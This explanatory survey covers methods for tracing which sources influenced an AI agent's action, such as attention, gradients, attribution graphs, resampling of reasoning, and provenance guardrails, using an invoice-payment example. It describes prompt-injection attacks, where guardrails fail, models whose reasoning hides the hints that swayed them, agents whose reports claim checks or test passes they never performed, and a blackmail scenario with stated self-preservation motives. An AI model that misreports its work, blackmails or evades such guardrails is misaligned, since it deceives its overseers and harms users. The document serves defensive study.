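An approver looking at the Harrow Print payment wants an answer within seconds, but reruns can take minutes. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested leave-one-out, which removes each passage in turn, on documents averaging 10,000 to 18,000 words. With 100-word passages, this took three to eight minutes per answer, even with a small model. The numbers the model produced while computing the payment already hold information about which text it used. Researchers read this information through attention weights, gradients and attribution graphs. All three need access to the model's internals, which the providers of the strongest models don't give. Training-data attribution is a separate subject because it concerns what taught the model to pay invoices, not what the model read in this run.

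### Attention weights

A language model represents each token in its context as a list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. In each layer, *attention* brings information from earlier tokens into the current one. The weight on an earlier token *j* is

exp(*m*ⱼ) / Σ exp(*m*ᵢ),

where *m*ⱼ measures how well token *j* matches a query computed for the current token, and the sum covers all the available tokens. The weights therefore add up to 1. Each layer has many *attention heads*, which do this in parallel with different weights. The simplest attribution method takes the weights from the digits 2207 back to each source and averages them over all heads.

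That average can mislead because heads do different jobs. *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, by Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, shows a model answering a question about field goals. One head attended mainly to the distances that appear in the answer, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated words. Weight also collects on a few tokens such as full stops, perhaps because the model gathers information about the whole sentence there. If the account digits match equally well in the invoice and the supplier record, neither copy can get more than half the weight.

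Attention also reflects outputs that the model gave some probability but didn't produce. If the model gives 2207 a 90 percent chance and 9913 most of the rest, it will probably attend to the old note as well. An average of attention weights is never negative, so the note would look like a source of 2207 even though it made 2207 less likely.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method, AT2, learns how far to trust each head. A source's score is the sum over all heads of

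(the head's coefficient) × (the head's attention from the output to the source).

AT2 finds its coefficients by removing random parts of 2,000 training examples, 32 times each, and fitting the scores to the measured changes in the output's probability. This takes about 64,000 model passes, but only once per model. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single pass. On three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, AT2 predicted the effects of actually removing parts of the input about as well as ContextCite's method, which fits a new formula for every answer. The documents in AT2's long-context test were at most 20,000 characters long, perhaps 5,000 tokens.

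AttnTrace instead averages each passage's five highest token weights, which keeps uninformative tokens from diluting the score. To handle duplicates, it measures attention on a random 40 percent of the passages, repeats this 30 times and averages the results. Wang, Geng and colleagues tested it on two kinds of attack, using Llama-3.1-8B. In one, they planted the same malicious instruction five times in a long document. In the other, they put up to five false passages among 50 search results. Each method picked five passages, and precision is the share of those that were malicious. The ranges cover three datasets per attack.

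| Method | Planted instructions: precision | Seconds | False passages: precision | Seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17–0.21 | 182–464 | 0.24–0.34 | 19–33 |
| Plain gradient | 0.05–0.08 | 7–11 | 0.11–0.33 | 1–2 |
| Average attention | 0.72–0.81 | 2–3 | 0.75–0.87 | under 1 |
| AT2 | 0.86–0.95 | 3–4 | 0.60–0.66 | 1–2 |
| Each passage on its own | 0.94–0.98 | 4–5 | 0.74–0.87 | 2 |
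| AttnTrace | 0.96–0.99 | 19–44 | 0.89–0.96 | 6–9 |

Leave-one-out probably does badly on the planted instructions because removing one copy leaves four others. AT2 did worse than plain averaging on the false passages, so its learned coefficients don't suit every task. The method in the fifth row reruns the model on one passage at a time and checks how likely the output is. It nearly matched AttnTrace on planted instructions in a fraction of the time, so looking inside the model isn't always faster. It works less well when the output depends on two passages together, a case AttnTrace handles.

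The answer key lists what the attackers planted, which isn't quite the same as what influenced the model. To check for influence, the researchers removed the five passages AttnTrace ranked highest and ran the model again. Across six kinds of planted instruction, the attacks succeeded 57 to 86 percent of the time before the removal and 1 to 3 percent afterward.

Unlike Shapley values, attention can describe the actual run that produced the payment to 2207. If a copying head attended to the supplier record but not the invoice while the model wrote the account number, that is some evidence that the agent followed the company's rule. AttnTrace's random subsets would weaken this evidence, because with five sources each subset keeps two, and three-quarters of the subsets that contain the invoice leave out the supplier record. AT2 reads the full prompt, so it seems better suited here, but its tests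 didn't cover two documents with the same answer.

For closed models, AttnTrace runs the model's output through Llama-3.1-8B and uses Llama's attention instead. It still found 92 percent of the planted instructions behind GPT-5's wrong answers. However, those instructions spelled out the wrong answer, so almost any model could have linked them to it. A substitute model's attention is much weaker evidence of which of two matching documents the original model copied from.

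### Gradients

A gradient measures how much an output changes when an input changes very slightly, and backpropagation gives it for every token after one forward and one backward pass. But small changes can miss redundant sources. Let *a* and *b* stand for how much of the invoice and the supplier record is present, from 0 to 1, and suppose the model's score for 2207 is

*F* = min(1, *a* + *b*).

With both documents present, *a* + *b* is 2, so a slight change to either leaves *F* at 1 and both gradients are 0.

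*Integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, adds up the gradients along a straight path to the real input *x* from a *baseline* *x*′, an input meant to carry no information. The score for input number *i* is

(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα.

The scores add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′). In the example, the path raises *a* and *b* together from 0 to 1. *F* reaches 1 when both are 1/2 and then stays there, so each gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The invoice and the record each get 1/2, the same as their Shapley values.

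Software replaces the integral with a sum over points on the path. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses 50 points, which requires 50 forward and backward passes. For the five Harrow Print sources, leave-one-out would take much less computation.

Choosing a baseline, the input that stands in for missing text, is harder. Researchers have used padding tokens, end-of-sequence tokens, zeros, mask tokens and an average over the vocabulary. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the baseline determines what the score measures. That paper's model was trained to fill in masked tokens, so a mask is a natural way to represent missing text. Ordinary models that predict the next token have no equivalent, and a half-erased account number is unlike anything in their training data.

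This may explain why results on integrated gradients conflict. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) concludes that they perform poorly for language models, because a path starting from zeros gave too much credit to the earliest tokens and obscured the decisive word. *GrAInS* (2025) found integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it compared. Both could be right if the other gradient methods are worse, and plain gradients had the lowest precision in AttnTrace's tests of planted instructions.

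Memory is also a limit. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used eight runs by a 70-billion-parameter model to compare ways of finding the sentences behind an agent's action. The gradient method ran out of memory on the long runs.

Small stand-in models avoid that limit. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) starts from a question about one aspect of an action, such as where an argument came from. The software gives a small open model the run so far and two options, the actual action and a version without the part in question. For the Harrow Print account, the second option would be to proceed without committing to 2207. The software then takes the gradient of the model's preference between the two options, gives extra weight to words related to the question, and combines the token scores into one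 score per step. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, and runs in two to three seconds.

They tested this on GPT-4.1 runs with a median of 23 earlier steps. Their full system uses three small models, and a fourth to choose when the three disagree. The table compares how often the full system picked the labelled source with how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 did when given the whole run.

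| Question | Gradient system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which policy governed the action? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Where did this argument come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Which earlier failure led to it? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| What led to the unsafe action? | 94.8% | 98.8% |

The system is least accurate at tracing an argument to its source, which is the task that matters most for the account number. In 73 percent of its errors on arguments, it chose a later mention of the information instead of the original. In one run, a tool returned the ZIP code 77242 at step 12, but the system chose step 17, where the agent had reused it. A text search for the first appearance of the ZIP code would have found step 12. Always using the fourth model, and giving it more candidates, raised accuracy on arguments to 51.5 percent.

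These figures don't measure influence on GPT-4.1. A language model drafted the answer key and people checked it, but nobody removed the labelled steps to see what would change. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues describe their output as evidence in the visible history, separate from causes inside the acting model. In another of their results, on runs by an open model, some stand-ins that were worse at reproducing the model's actions found the labelled sources more often than the model itself did. High scores therefore seem to reflect skill at tracing how information moves through the text. That helps an auditor but doesn't show which copy of 2207 the agent relied on.

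### Attribution graphs

Attention and gradient scores leave out the steps between reading 2207 and writing it. Anthropic's 2025 work on *circuit tracing* introduced attribution graphs to show those steps. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describe a common way to build one:

1. Each layer contains a block, called an MLP, that processes every token separately. Researchers train a *transcoder* to imitate this block using a large set of *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature has one recognizable meaning.
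2. For a given prompt, they replace the MLPs with the transcoders and add error terms to correct whatever the transcoders get wrong. This *local replacement model* behaves exactly like the original, but only on that prompt.
3. They freeze the attention weights and the scaling factors at their values for the prompt. The connections between features are then linear, so contributions simply add up.
4. They draw a node for each input token, active feature and candidate output token. The edge from *s* to *t* has the value *a*ₛ × *w*ₛₜ, where *a*ₛ is the activation of *s* and *w*ₛₜ is the strength of the connection.

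To explain an output, an analyst follows the strongest edges backwards from it. Suppose a feature for "the supplier's account" adds 8 units to the score for 2207, and 60 percent of the feature's input comes from the supplier record, 30 percent from the invoice and 10 percent from an error term. Ignoring constants, 4.8 of the 8 units come from the record and 2.4 from the invoice, and the remaining 0.8 is unexplained.

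Freezing attention is a serious limitation in the payment example. If the agent copies 2207 from one of two documents, attention heads probably determine which one, and the graph treats that selection as given. The graph could show that the number came from the supplier record, but not why the model attended to that record instead of the invoice. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes a software library for building these graphs, cites later work on tracing attention itself.

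The graphs also take a lot of computing and human work. Someone has to train transcoders for each model, and people usually have to work out what the features mean. *ADAG* (2026) uses the model's own neurons in place of trained features, then groups and describes them automatically. The size of the graphs is a harder problem to fix. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* keeps only the 7,500 most influential features, partly because larger graphs fit poorly in memory. For an agent's context of 20,000 tokens, that would be fewer than one feature for every two tokens.

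Researchers often test a graph by suppressing a feature and checking whether the output changes as predicted. This checks the model's internal steps, but doesn't measure how well the graph would predict the effect of deleting an invoice from the input.

### Long runs and readable results

An approver needs to see which source a value came from, such as "account: supplier record", not a feature in layer 17 or a highlighted full stop. Attention and gradient scores for individual tokens can be combined into one score per source, but how they are combined affects the ranking. Adding them up favors long sources, so a long email could outrank a one-line supplier record. When Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues corrected for length, the right source ranked higher in two of their three small models and lower in the third.

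Scoring a single argument is straightforward, because the software can start from the account digits alone. Following influence through several steps is harder, because attention may lead back only to the agent's own summary. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence back through such intermediate text. Its graphs connect pieces of text rather than features inside the model. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) also links tokens to tokens, and speeds this up by processing many tokens at once. In batches of 32, a context of 20,000 tokens would still take 625 backward passes.

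None of the three families has yet been shown to trace an argument reliably through a long run. AttnTrace's agent test used 50 notes retrieved from memory, three of them malicious. The question-based gradient system handles many steps but is weak on arguments. Chen and colleagues' benchmark has runs with up to 97 components, but its two baseline methods rerun the model.

For now, these methods are most useful for choosing which passages to check with a rerun. In one test, AttnTrace took 36 seconds to find a hidden instruction in an 18,350-word paper. An investigator could use it on a long agent run, then rerun the agent with the few highest-ranked passages removed or changed and see whether the account number changes.

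## Checking the reasons and citations the agent gives

The easiest way to find out where account 2207 came from is to ask the agent. It may already have given an answer in its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it acts), in a summary for the user, or in a citation. These are all declared links, which Wang and colleagues rank as the weakest kind of link. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it reflects what influenced the output. An explanation can be plausible, and even describe a good reason for the payment, without being faithful.

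### Planting a hint

To test a model's written reasoning, an experimenter adds a cue that pushes the model towards a particular answer, then checks whether the reasoning mentions the cue. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that their cues included attributing an answer to an authority figure and arranging the answers in a pattern. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their reasoning.

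Anthropic's 2025 study gave six kinds of hint to reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 percent. When further training led models to exploit hints more, their reasoning disclosed this less than 2 percent of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that answer. The five hints that added text produced 10,276 switches, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the model had acknowledged the hint in its reasoning. The overall rate was 69.7 percent, ranging from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.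 It also depended on the hint:

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged |
| --- | --- |
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer as correct | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorized access to the answer key | 79.4% |

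The hint with the lowest rate most resembles an agent's stored note, so if the old note about account 9913 swayed the agent, the agent might well not mention it.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent here, against 39 percent in Anthropic's study. Young thinks more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement explain part of the difference. A second classifier gave 94.8 percent for the same responses. The test also needs models that still follow the hints, and some newer ones rarely do.

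An approver who sees only the agent's final message will learn less than one who sees its reasoning. In a rough keyword count, Young found words referring to the hint in about 87.5 percent of reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero.

Agents may fail to mention useful sources more often than harmful ones. Young cites a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. An agent that copied the right account number from an invoice might therefore not mention the invoice.

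### Cues that arrive through a tool

In most hint experiments the cue is in the user's message, but an agent gets much of its information from tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) compared the two sources in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They asked models for advice on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. A cue revealing a preference, such as liberal or conservative, appeared with the same wording in either the user's message or a tool result.

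The measure was the share of answers matching the preference for which the model had written in its reasoning that it would tailor the answer. For all 15 open-weight models, this share was lower when the cue came from a tool. The drop ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The share was also lower when the models had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails or browsing history, than when they read a summary of it.

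A model may sometimes be right not to mention a preference, because its answer can match the preference by chance. OLMo rarely followed cues from tools, so many of its matching answers may not have been tailored.

Telling the agent to name its sources doesn't reliably help. Gema and colleagues instructed the models to attribute each relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap in disclosure between cues in user messages and cues in tool results on seven models, but widened it on four. On the three Qwen models, the gap narrowed mostly because the models got worse at disclosing cues in the user's message.

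Another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, read the transcripts to look for answers that followed the preference. Seeing the reasoning as well as the answer slightly improved its detection when the cue came from the user, but did not clearly improve it when the cue came from a tool.

### Testing a single step of the reasoning

A hint experiment reveals what the model left out of its reasoning. Whether the sentences it did write had any effect is a separate matter. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, tested this by cutting the reasoning off just before a sentence, letting the model continue from there 100 times, and comparing the final answers with those from 100 continuations that kept the sentence. If the model immediately writes the same thing again, the comparison reveals little, so they used only continuations in which the replacement sentence had a different meaning. The importance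 of a sentence *S* is

D( *p*(answer | a different sentence) ‖ *p*(answer | *S*) ),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

One study analysed 20 solutions to maths problems by a model with 14 billion parameters. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more than sentences that recalled a fact or did a calculation. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until it proposed converting the number to decimal in its thirteenth sentence, which led to the right answer, 19. A test that stopped the model at that sentence and made it answer would have missed the sentence's importance, because the model hadn't yet done the conversion.

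The method is expensive. The solutions averaged 144 sentences, so testing every sentence in one of them takes about 14,400 continuations.

Reading the sentences takes less work than measuring their effect on the answer, but it is a poor substitute. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two similar sentences from a geometry solution, both suggesting that the model might have made an error. The first had no effect on the chance of reaching the same final answer, while the second raised it from about 52 to 94 percent.

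They then asked language models to identify the steps that changed this chance by more than 10 percentage points. Only 1.8 percent of steps in a small Qwen model's solutions had that large an effect. The best judge scored a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the measurements. Models trained for the task reached about half of that maximum when the final answer was wrong, but only 10 to 20 percent when it was right. A person reading about a payment may do better than a model reading maths, but an approver who finds the agent's reasoning convincing has still learned little about which parts of it affected the proposal.

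A sentence can also have no measured effect because the model would have reached the same result without it. Du and colleagues point out that such a step may still be logically necessary. If the agent writes "the supplier record gives 2207" and the account stays the same in all 100 continuations without that sentence, the record may still have affected the choice of account even though the sentence did not.

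### Stated motives and removed ideas

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applied resampling to a scenario in which models blackmail someone, apparently to protect themselves. Because models often bring back a removed idea, the researchers kept resampling until it stayed out of the rest of the reasoning. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts. Removing them hardly changed the decision, so the stated motive probably did not drive it. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect. An agent's statement that it is following company policy on account numbers could have just as little effect on what it does.

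Editing the agent's reasoning by hand can give misleading results. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail, the models often ignored or soon overrode them. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. So if an investigator types a doubt about the supplier record into the agent's reasoning and nothing changes, this is weak evidence that such doubts don't matter.

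Macar and colleagues also studied how a hint affects a model's answer when the model's reasoning doesn't mention it. They took such reasoning and pasted longer and longer portions of it into a prompt without the hint. Across 40 questions, the hinted answer usually became gradually more likely as the pasted portion grew. The hint had biased many small choices, and the model wrote "Wait" 30 percent less often when given a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) similarly found that reasoning can affect the answer even if the model never mentions the hint.

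### What agents report after acting

An agent's report of its work is easier to check than its reasoning, because the software separately logs what the agent did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared reports with logs for 5,851 real sessions with coding agents. The average report referred to 9.4 percent of the agent's actions. Much of this is ordinary brevity, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. Omissions were only slightly more common in sessions where the developer later changed the agent's code, so a sparse report is hardly a warning sign.

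The agents also wrote plans, and on average abandoned 27.7 percent of the planned steps. When an agent kept to its plan, its report tended to match the log. The further it departed from the plan, the more the sequence of actions in its report resembled the plan rather than the log, with a rank correlation of 0.55. The measure is coarse because it compares only types of action, such as reading or writing a file. Still, the result suggests that a payments agent that planned to check the supplier record but skipped the lookup might report having checked it.

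Some reports contained claims that the log didn't support. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched the test files. Another reported pushing its changes to a shared repository but had never run the command. When the researchers checked 99 claims by hand, they found no supporting action for 63. They had drawn the sample from across a model judge's verdict categories, so 63 of 99 is not an estimate of the rate in reports generally. The judge had accepted 37 of those 63 claims, so a second model checking an agent's report may miss many errors.

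### Two ways a citation can fail

A citation can point to text that doesn't support the claim, or to text that supports it but that the model didn't use. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call the first a failure of correctness and the second a failure of faithfulness. They count a citation as faithful only if the document supports the claim and causally affected it.

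An approver can catch the first failure by reading the source. If the agent cites the supplier record for the amount of €1,840, the approver will see that the record contains no amount. The 63 unsupported claims in the coding reports are a similar failure, except that the source is the log.

Reading the cited source won't catch the second failure. The supplier record contains 2207, so the citation for the account is correct even if the agent copied the number from the invoice.

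Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. They took short phrases that the model had cited in its answers, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to other documents, and asked the same questions again. In cases where the same phrase reappeared in the new answer, they counted how often the model cited the altered document for it:

| Document that received the phrase | Cited for the phrase |
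| --- | --- |
| A random document | 12% |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

A bare phrase in a random document supports nothing, so the 12 percent also measures the first kind of failure. Wallat and colleagues take the higher figures as evidence that the model often settles on an answer and then looks for a document with matching words. That seems plausible, but some of the relevant documents may have contained real support. The figures also measure how often the model cited documents with planted phrases, so they don't mean that 57 percent of its ordinary citations were unfaithful. The model dates from 2024, and current ones may behave differently.

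### Treating the reason as a hypothesis

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests an explanation by using it to predict how the model will respond to an edited prompt. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short function for random numbers. An investigating model proposed that the parameter names "max" and "min" had misled it. If so, neutral names should prevent the error. Gemma made the error in 26 of 30 responses with the original names and in 1 of 30 with "a" and "b".

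A full investigation, with 5 to 15 such experiments, costs about one to two dollars. Karvonen and colleagues also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none helped a model predict which edits would change the behaviour. For now, running the edit is the more dependable check.

Suppose the agent tells the approver, "I took account 2207 from the supplier record." An investigator could test this as follows:

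1. **Check the log and the record.** The agent must have looked up the record before proposing the payment, and the result must contain 2207. If either is missing, the stated reason is false and there is no need to rerun anything.
2. **Remove the record.** Also remove any sentences in which the agent repeated or relied on its contents. Then run the proposal step 30 times with these changes and 30 times without, and compare how often the agent proposes 2207.
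3. **Change the number if removal has no effect.** Put the record back with account 3318 in place of 2207, leave the invoice as it is, and run the step another 30 times.
4. **Remove the sources the agent didn't mention.** The old note and the stranger's email each get the same treatment as the record in step 2.

Suppose the agent proposes 2207 in all 30 unchanged runs and in 29 of the 30 runs without the record. Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as having no effect if it shifts the behaviour by 15 percentage points or less, so by their standard removing the record has no effect. But this doesn't refute the agent's statement, because the agent could have relied on the invoice instead when the record was missing.

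The third step is more informative. If the agent now mostly proposes 3318, the result fits the reason it gave. If it mostly proposes 2207, that reason is probably false. If it mostly asks the user about the mismatch, the test is inconclusive.

The fourth step can show that a true reason is incomplete. If removing the email makes the agent much less likely to pay at all, the email helped prompt the payment, even if the account number came from the supplier record. All these reruns show how the agent usually behaves with this context, but the run that produced the October proposal could have been an exception.

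## Separating what influenced an action from what was allowed to determine it

Suppose an investigator reruns the agent and finds that it proposes a different account whenever the number in the supplier record changes. This establishes that the record determined account 2207, but the approver still can't tell whether anything is wrong, because the influence score could have been much the same if the agent had taken 5530 from the stranger's email. The user named Harrow Print and left the agent to find the account number, so the number had to come from some source, and the approver needs the company's rule to know which source the agent should have used.

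*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes two graphs that software should evaluate together when an agent calls a tool. One records the authority people have delegated to the agent, and the other records where the content behind the call came from. Influence measurements add detail only to the second graph.

### Moving one value from the user to a tool

Ahad and colleagues tested how an influence score responds when the source of a value changes but the authorization doesn't. They built 24 cases, six each for sending money, sending an email, adding someone to a calendar event and adding someone to Slack. In one version of each case, the user's request contains a value the action needs, such as Alice's account number. In the other, a legitimate tool returns the same value. The user's permission, the action and its effect are identical in both.

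They used the score from Kim and colleagues' CausalArmor, which compares how much an action depends on the user's request and on outside sources. They rebuilt the score from the published description because no released code was available. A lower score means outside sources matter more, which CausalArmor treats as a sign of an attack. They calculated the score using probabilities from two models, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-12B.

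Moving the value to the tool lowered the score in all 24 cases under both models. Nearly all of the shift (99.7 percent for Llama and 96.4 percent for Gemma) came from the value that had moved, so the score was tracking influence correctly. The researchers then made the action unauthorized, for example by sending the money to Mallory instead of Alice, and compared the two effects:

| | Llama | Gemma |
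| --- | --- | --- |
| Average change when a tool supplies the value | −1.18 | −1.01 |
| Average change when the action becomes unauthorized | −0.53 | −0.46 |
| Cases where the harmless change had the larger effect | 23 of 24 | 14 of 24 |

Unauthorized actions scored lower on average, so the score contains information about attacks. But an ordinary lookup changed the score more. For Gemma, the lookup had the larger effect on average, but in only a little over half of the cases. The researchers wrote the unauthorized actions themselves and had the models score them, so the test doesn't measure how often an agent would choose such an action.

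The same pattern appeared across 29 decisions from benchmark tasks with no attack. The user's request dominated the score in 75 percent of decisions when the user had supplied the needed value, and in 16.7 percent when the agent had to look it up.

### Turning the score into a decision

A company could try to set the alarm threshold low enough for legitimate payments to pass. At the thresholds where Ahad and colleagues saw no false alarms, the Llama scores flagged 12 of 48 unauthorized actions and the Gemma scores flagged 18. With the threshold at zero, the Gemma scores flagged 44 of the 48 unauthorized actions, but also 35 of 48 authorized ones.

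AgentWatcher, another guardrail, uses a language model to check the text that influenced an action against written rules. When the outside text agreed with the user's request, AgentWatcher flagged 4 of 24 authorized actions and 21 of 24 unauthorized ones. When the two conflicted, it flagged all 48 actions, including the authorized ones. A monitor like this might therefore stop the correct payment to 2207 if the stranger's email contained a conflicting instruction, even though the agent had ignored that instruction.

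AttriGuard, by He and colleagues, automatically passes a call that the agent repeats after the software rewrites the outside text, and may send other calls to another model for review. Ahad and colleagues put 240 authorized and 240 unauthorized calls through this process:

| | Authorized calls | Unauthorized calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed automatically | 70 | 138 |
| Went to review | 169 | 101 |
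| Blocked at review | 112 (66%) | 86 (85%) |
| Blocked overall | 113 (47%) | 87 (36%) |

The review was stricter on unauthorized calls, but more than half of those calls never reached it, because the agent proposed the same call again after the rewriting. The study doesn't establish why the agent did this, but the rewritten text may still have contained the wrong value, which the agent then took as a fact. The overall difference in blocking could be due to chance, because the 95 percent interval runs from 36 percentage points fewer unauthorized calls blocked to 15 points more.

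AttriGuard did better in complete runs. On 14 tasks with conflicting outside text, the unauthorized outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and 2 of 70 with it. After AttriGuard blocked an unauthorized call, the agent went on to do what the user had asked in 12 of 13 cases. After it blocked an authorized call, the agent failed to achieve the authorized outcome in all nine cases. These results come from few cases, but they suggest that wrongly rejecting the payment to 2207 could leave Harrow Print unpaid.

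### A stale note that matters only when the record is missing

An influence test can also miss a source that isn't allowed to determine the action but would do so under slightly different conditions. Liao and colleagues looked for such sources in their 450 tasks. The application sets the rule for which sources may determine a choice. In these tasks, current requests, trusted current records and explicit policies may do so, but old memories, outside notes and records about someone else may not.

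The researchers labelled every removable piece of context three times, once for the choice of tool and once for each of two arguments. A piece is *valid* for a choice if it has authority and supports the right answer, *invalid* if it lacks authority and contains a competing answer, and *neutral* in most other cases. For the Harrow Print account, the supplier record is valid, and the old note and the stranger's email are invalid. For the payee, the old note is neutral unless it names a different supplier.

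The invoice would be labeled neutral for the account because it has no authority but agrees with the record. These labels therefore can't show whether the agent took the right number from the wrong document.

One experiment does include unauthorized sources that agree with the right answer. It added a statement to the prompt with a marker describing its source as either trusted and current or untrusted and external, and varied only the marker. Across five open-weight models, changing the marker changed the chosen tool or argument in 5.4 percent of cases where the statement competed with the right answer, and in 1.7 percent of cases where the statement supported that answer.

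Marking the competing statement as untrusted corrected 4.0 percent of the models' choices in these cases and introduced errors in 1.2 percent. But the models didn't ignore untrusted statements completely, as they made errors in 9.5 percent of cases with an untrusted competing statement, compared with 6.7 percent with no added statement. The markers were only words in the prompt, so the results may differ when a source's status is apparent from the tool that returned it.

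Stating the authority rule in the prompt helped some models much more than others. The rule lowered the overall error rate with an untrusted competing statement from 14.9 to 9.5 percent. Mistral-Small's rate fell from 20.8 to 2.7 percent, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite's did not improve. Harrow Print's customer should probably write its account rule into the agent's instructions, but can't rely on the agent to follow it.

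Liao and colleagues also removed one valid piece from each task, then removed the invalid pieces as well. In one task, the user had authorized two bags for a flight, but an old stored preference was for four. With everything present, the small model Qwen3-4B answered two. It answered four without the authorization and two again when the old preference was also removed, which showed that the authorization had been masking the old preference's effect.

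This pattern of right, wrong and right again occurred in 2.4 percent of 12,120 comparisons, ranging from 0.5 to 4.1 percent across four models. Every task was designed to include competing evidence, so the figure doesn't estimate how often the pattern occurs in practice.

The old note about account 9913 could be masked in the same way. To find out, an investigator would have to remove both copies of 2207, since the agent could otherwise fall back on the invoice. With the stranger's email left out throughout, two agents that both propose the correct payment might behave like this:

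| What the agent can read | Agent that disregards the note | Agent that would use the note |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier record, invoice and note | proposes 2207 | proposes 2207 |
| The same, without either copy of 2207 | asks the user | proposes 9913 |
| The same, without the note as well | asks the user | asks the user |

Even if the test shows that the agent would use the note, the October payment is still correct. The approver should approve it and have someone correct or delete the note before the supplier lookup fails.

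The value of such a test depends on knowing which sources have authority, and people don't always agree about that. Three outside annotators with PhD-level training used a written guide to relabel 2,400 combinations of source and choice. All three chose the same label 67.1 percent of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.608. Counting only whether the label was "invalid", agreement was 85.4 percent and kappa was 0.626. The annotators' consensus matched the original labels 78.9 percent of the time.

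The researchers had already excluded tasks with ambiguous goals or several acceptable actions, so real cases are probably harder. It seems unreasonable to expect an approver to work out authority from scratch for every payment.

### Checking that the context justifies the action

She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, present a guardrail called ProvenanceGuard that doesn't measure influence. Before a tool call that would change something outside the agent, it has a language model look for evidence that justifies the call. It makes three checks and stops the call at the first failure:

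1. The tool must suit the step that the agent says it is working on. A user who wants to request $30 from Daniel should not get a call that sends Daniel money.
2. The arguments must suit that step, and each must follow from the request or an earlier tool result. An amount of $300 fails if the user said $30. Text that the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email, is exempt.
3. The context must leave only one reasonable interpretation. If a user says only "handle it" about a payment request, the agent could either pay or decline, so it should ask. The model makes this check without seeing the proposed call, which could bias its answer.

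The researchers compared ProvenanceGuard with a model that simply judged whether the call was right, and with a single prompt that described the same three kinds of evidence. They used recorded runs from two benchmarks and averaged the results over 11 models:

| | Simple judge | Single prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong actions missed, Agent-SafetyBench | 44.3% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
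| Wrong actions missed, WorkBench | 32.4% | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| Correct runs stopped, Agent-SafetyBench | 10.9% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Successful runs stopped, WorkBench | 31.2% | 36.8% | 13.0% |

Most Agent-SafetyBench runs involve requests that leave out necessary information, which the third check looks for. WorkBench has a wider mix of errors, and the gains there were uneven. With ProvenanceGuard, GPT-5 missed more of the wrong actions than it did as a simple judge (7.4 percent versus 2.3 percent) but stopped fewer successful runs (13.2 percent versus 45.2 percent). The Agent-SafetyBench figures for correct runs come from only 34 runs, too few to show whether ProvenanceGuard causes more false alarms.

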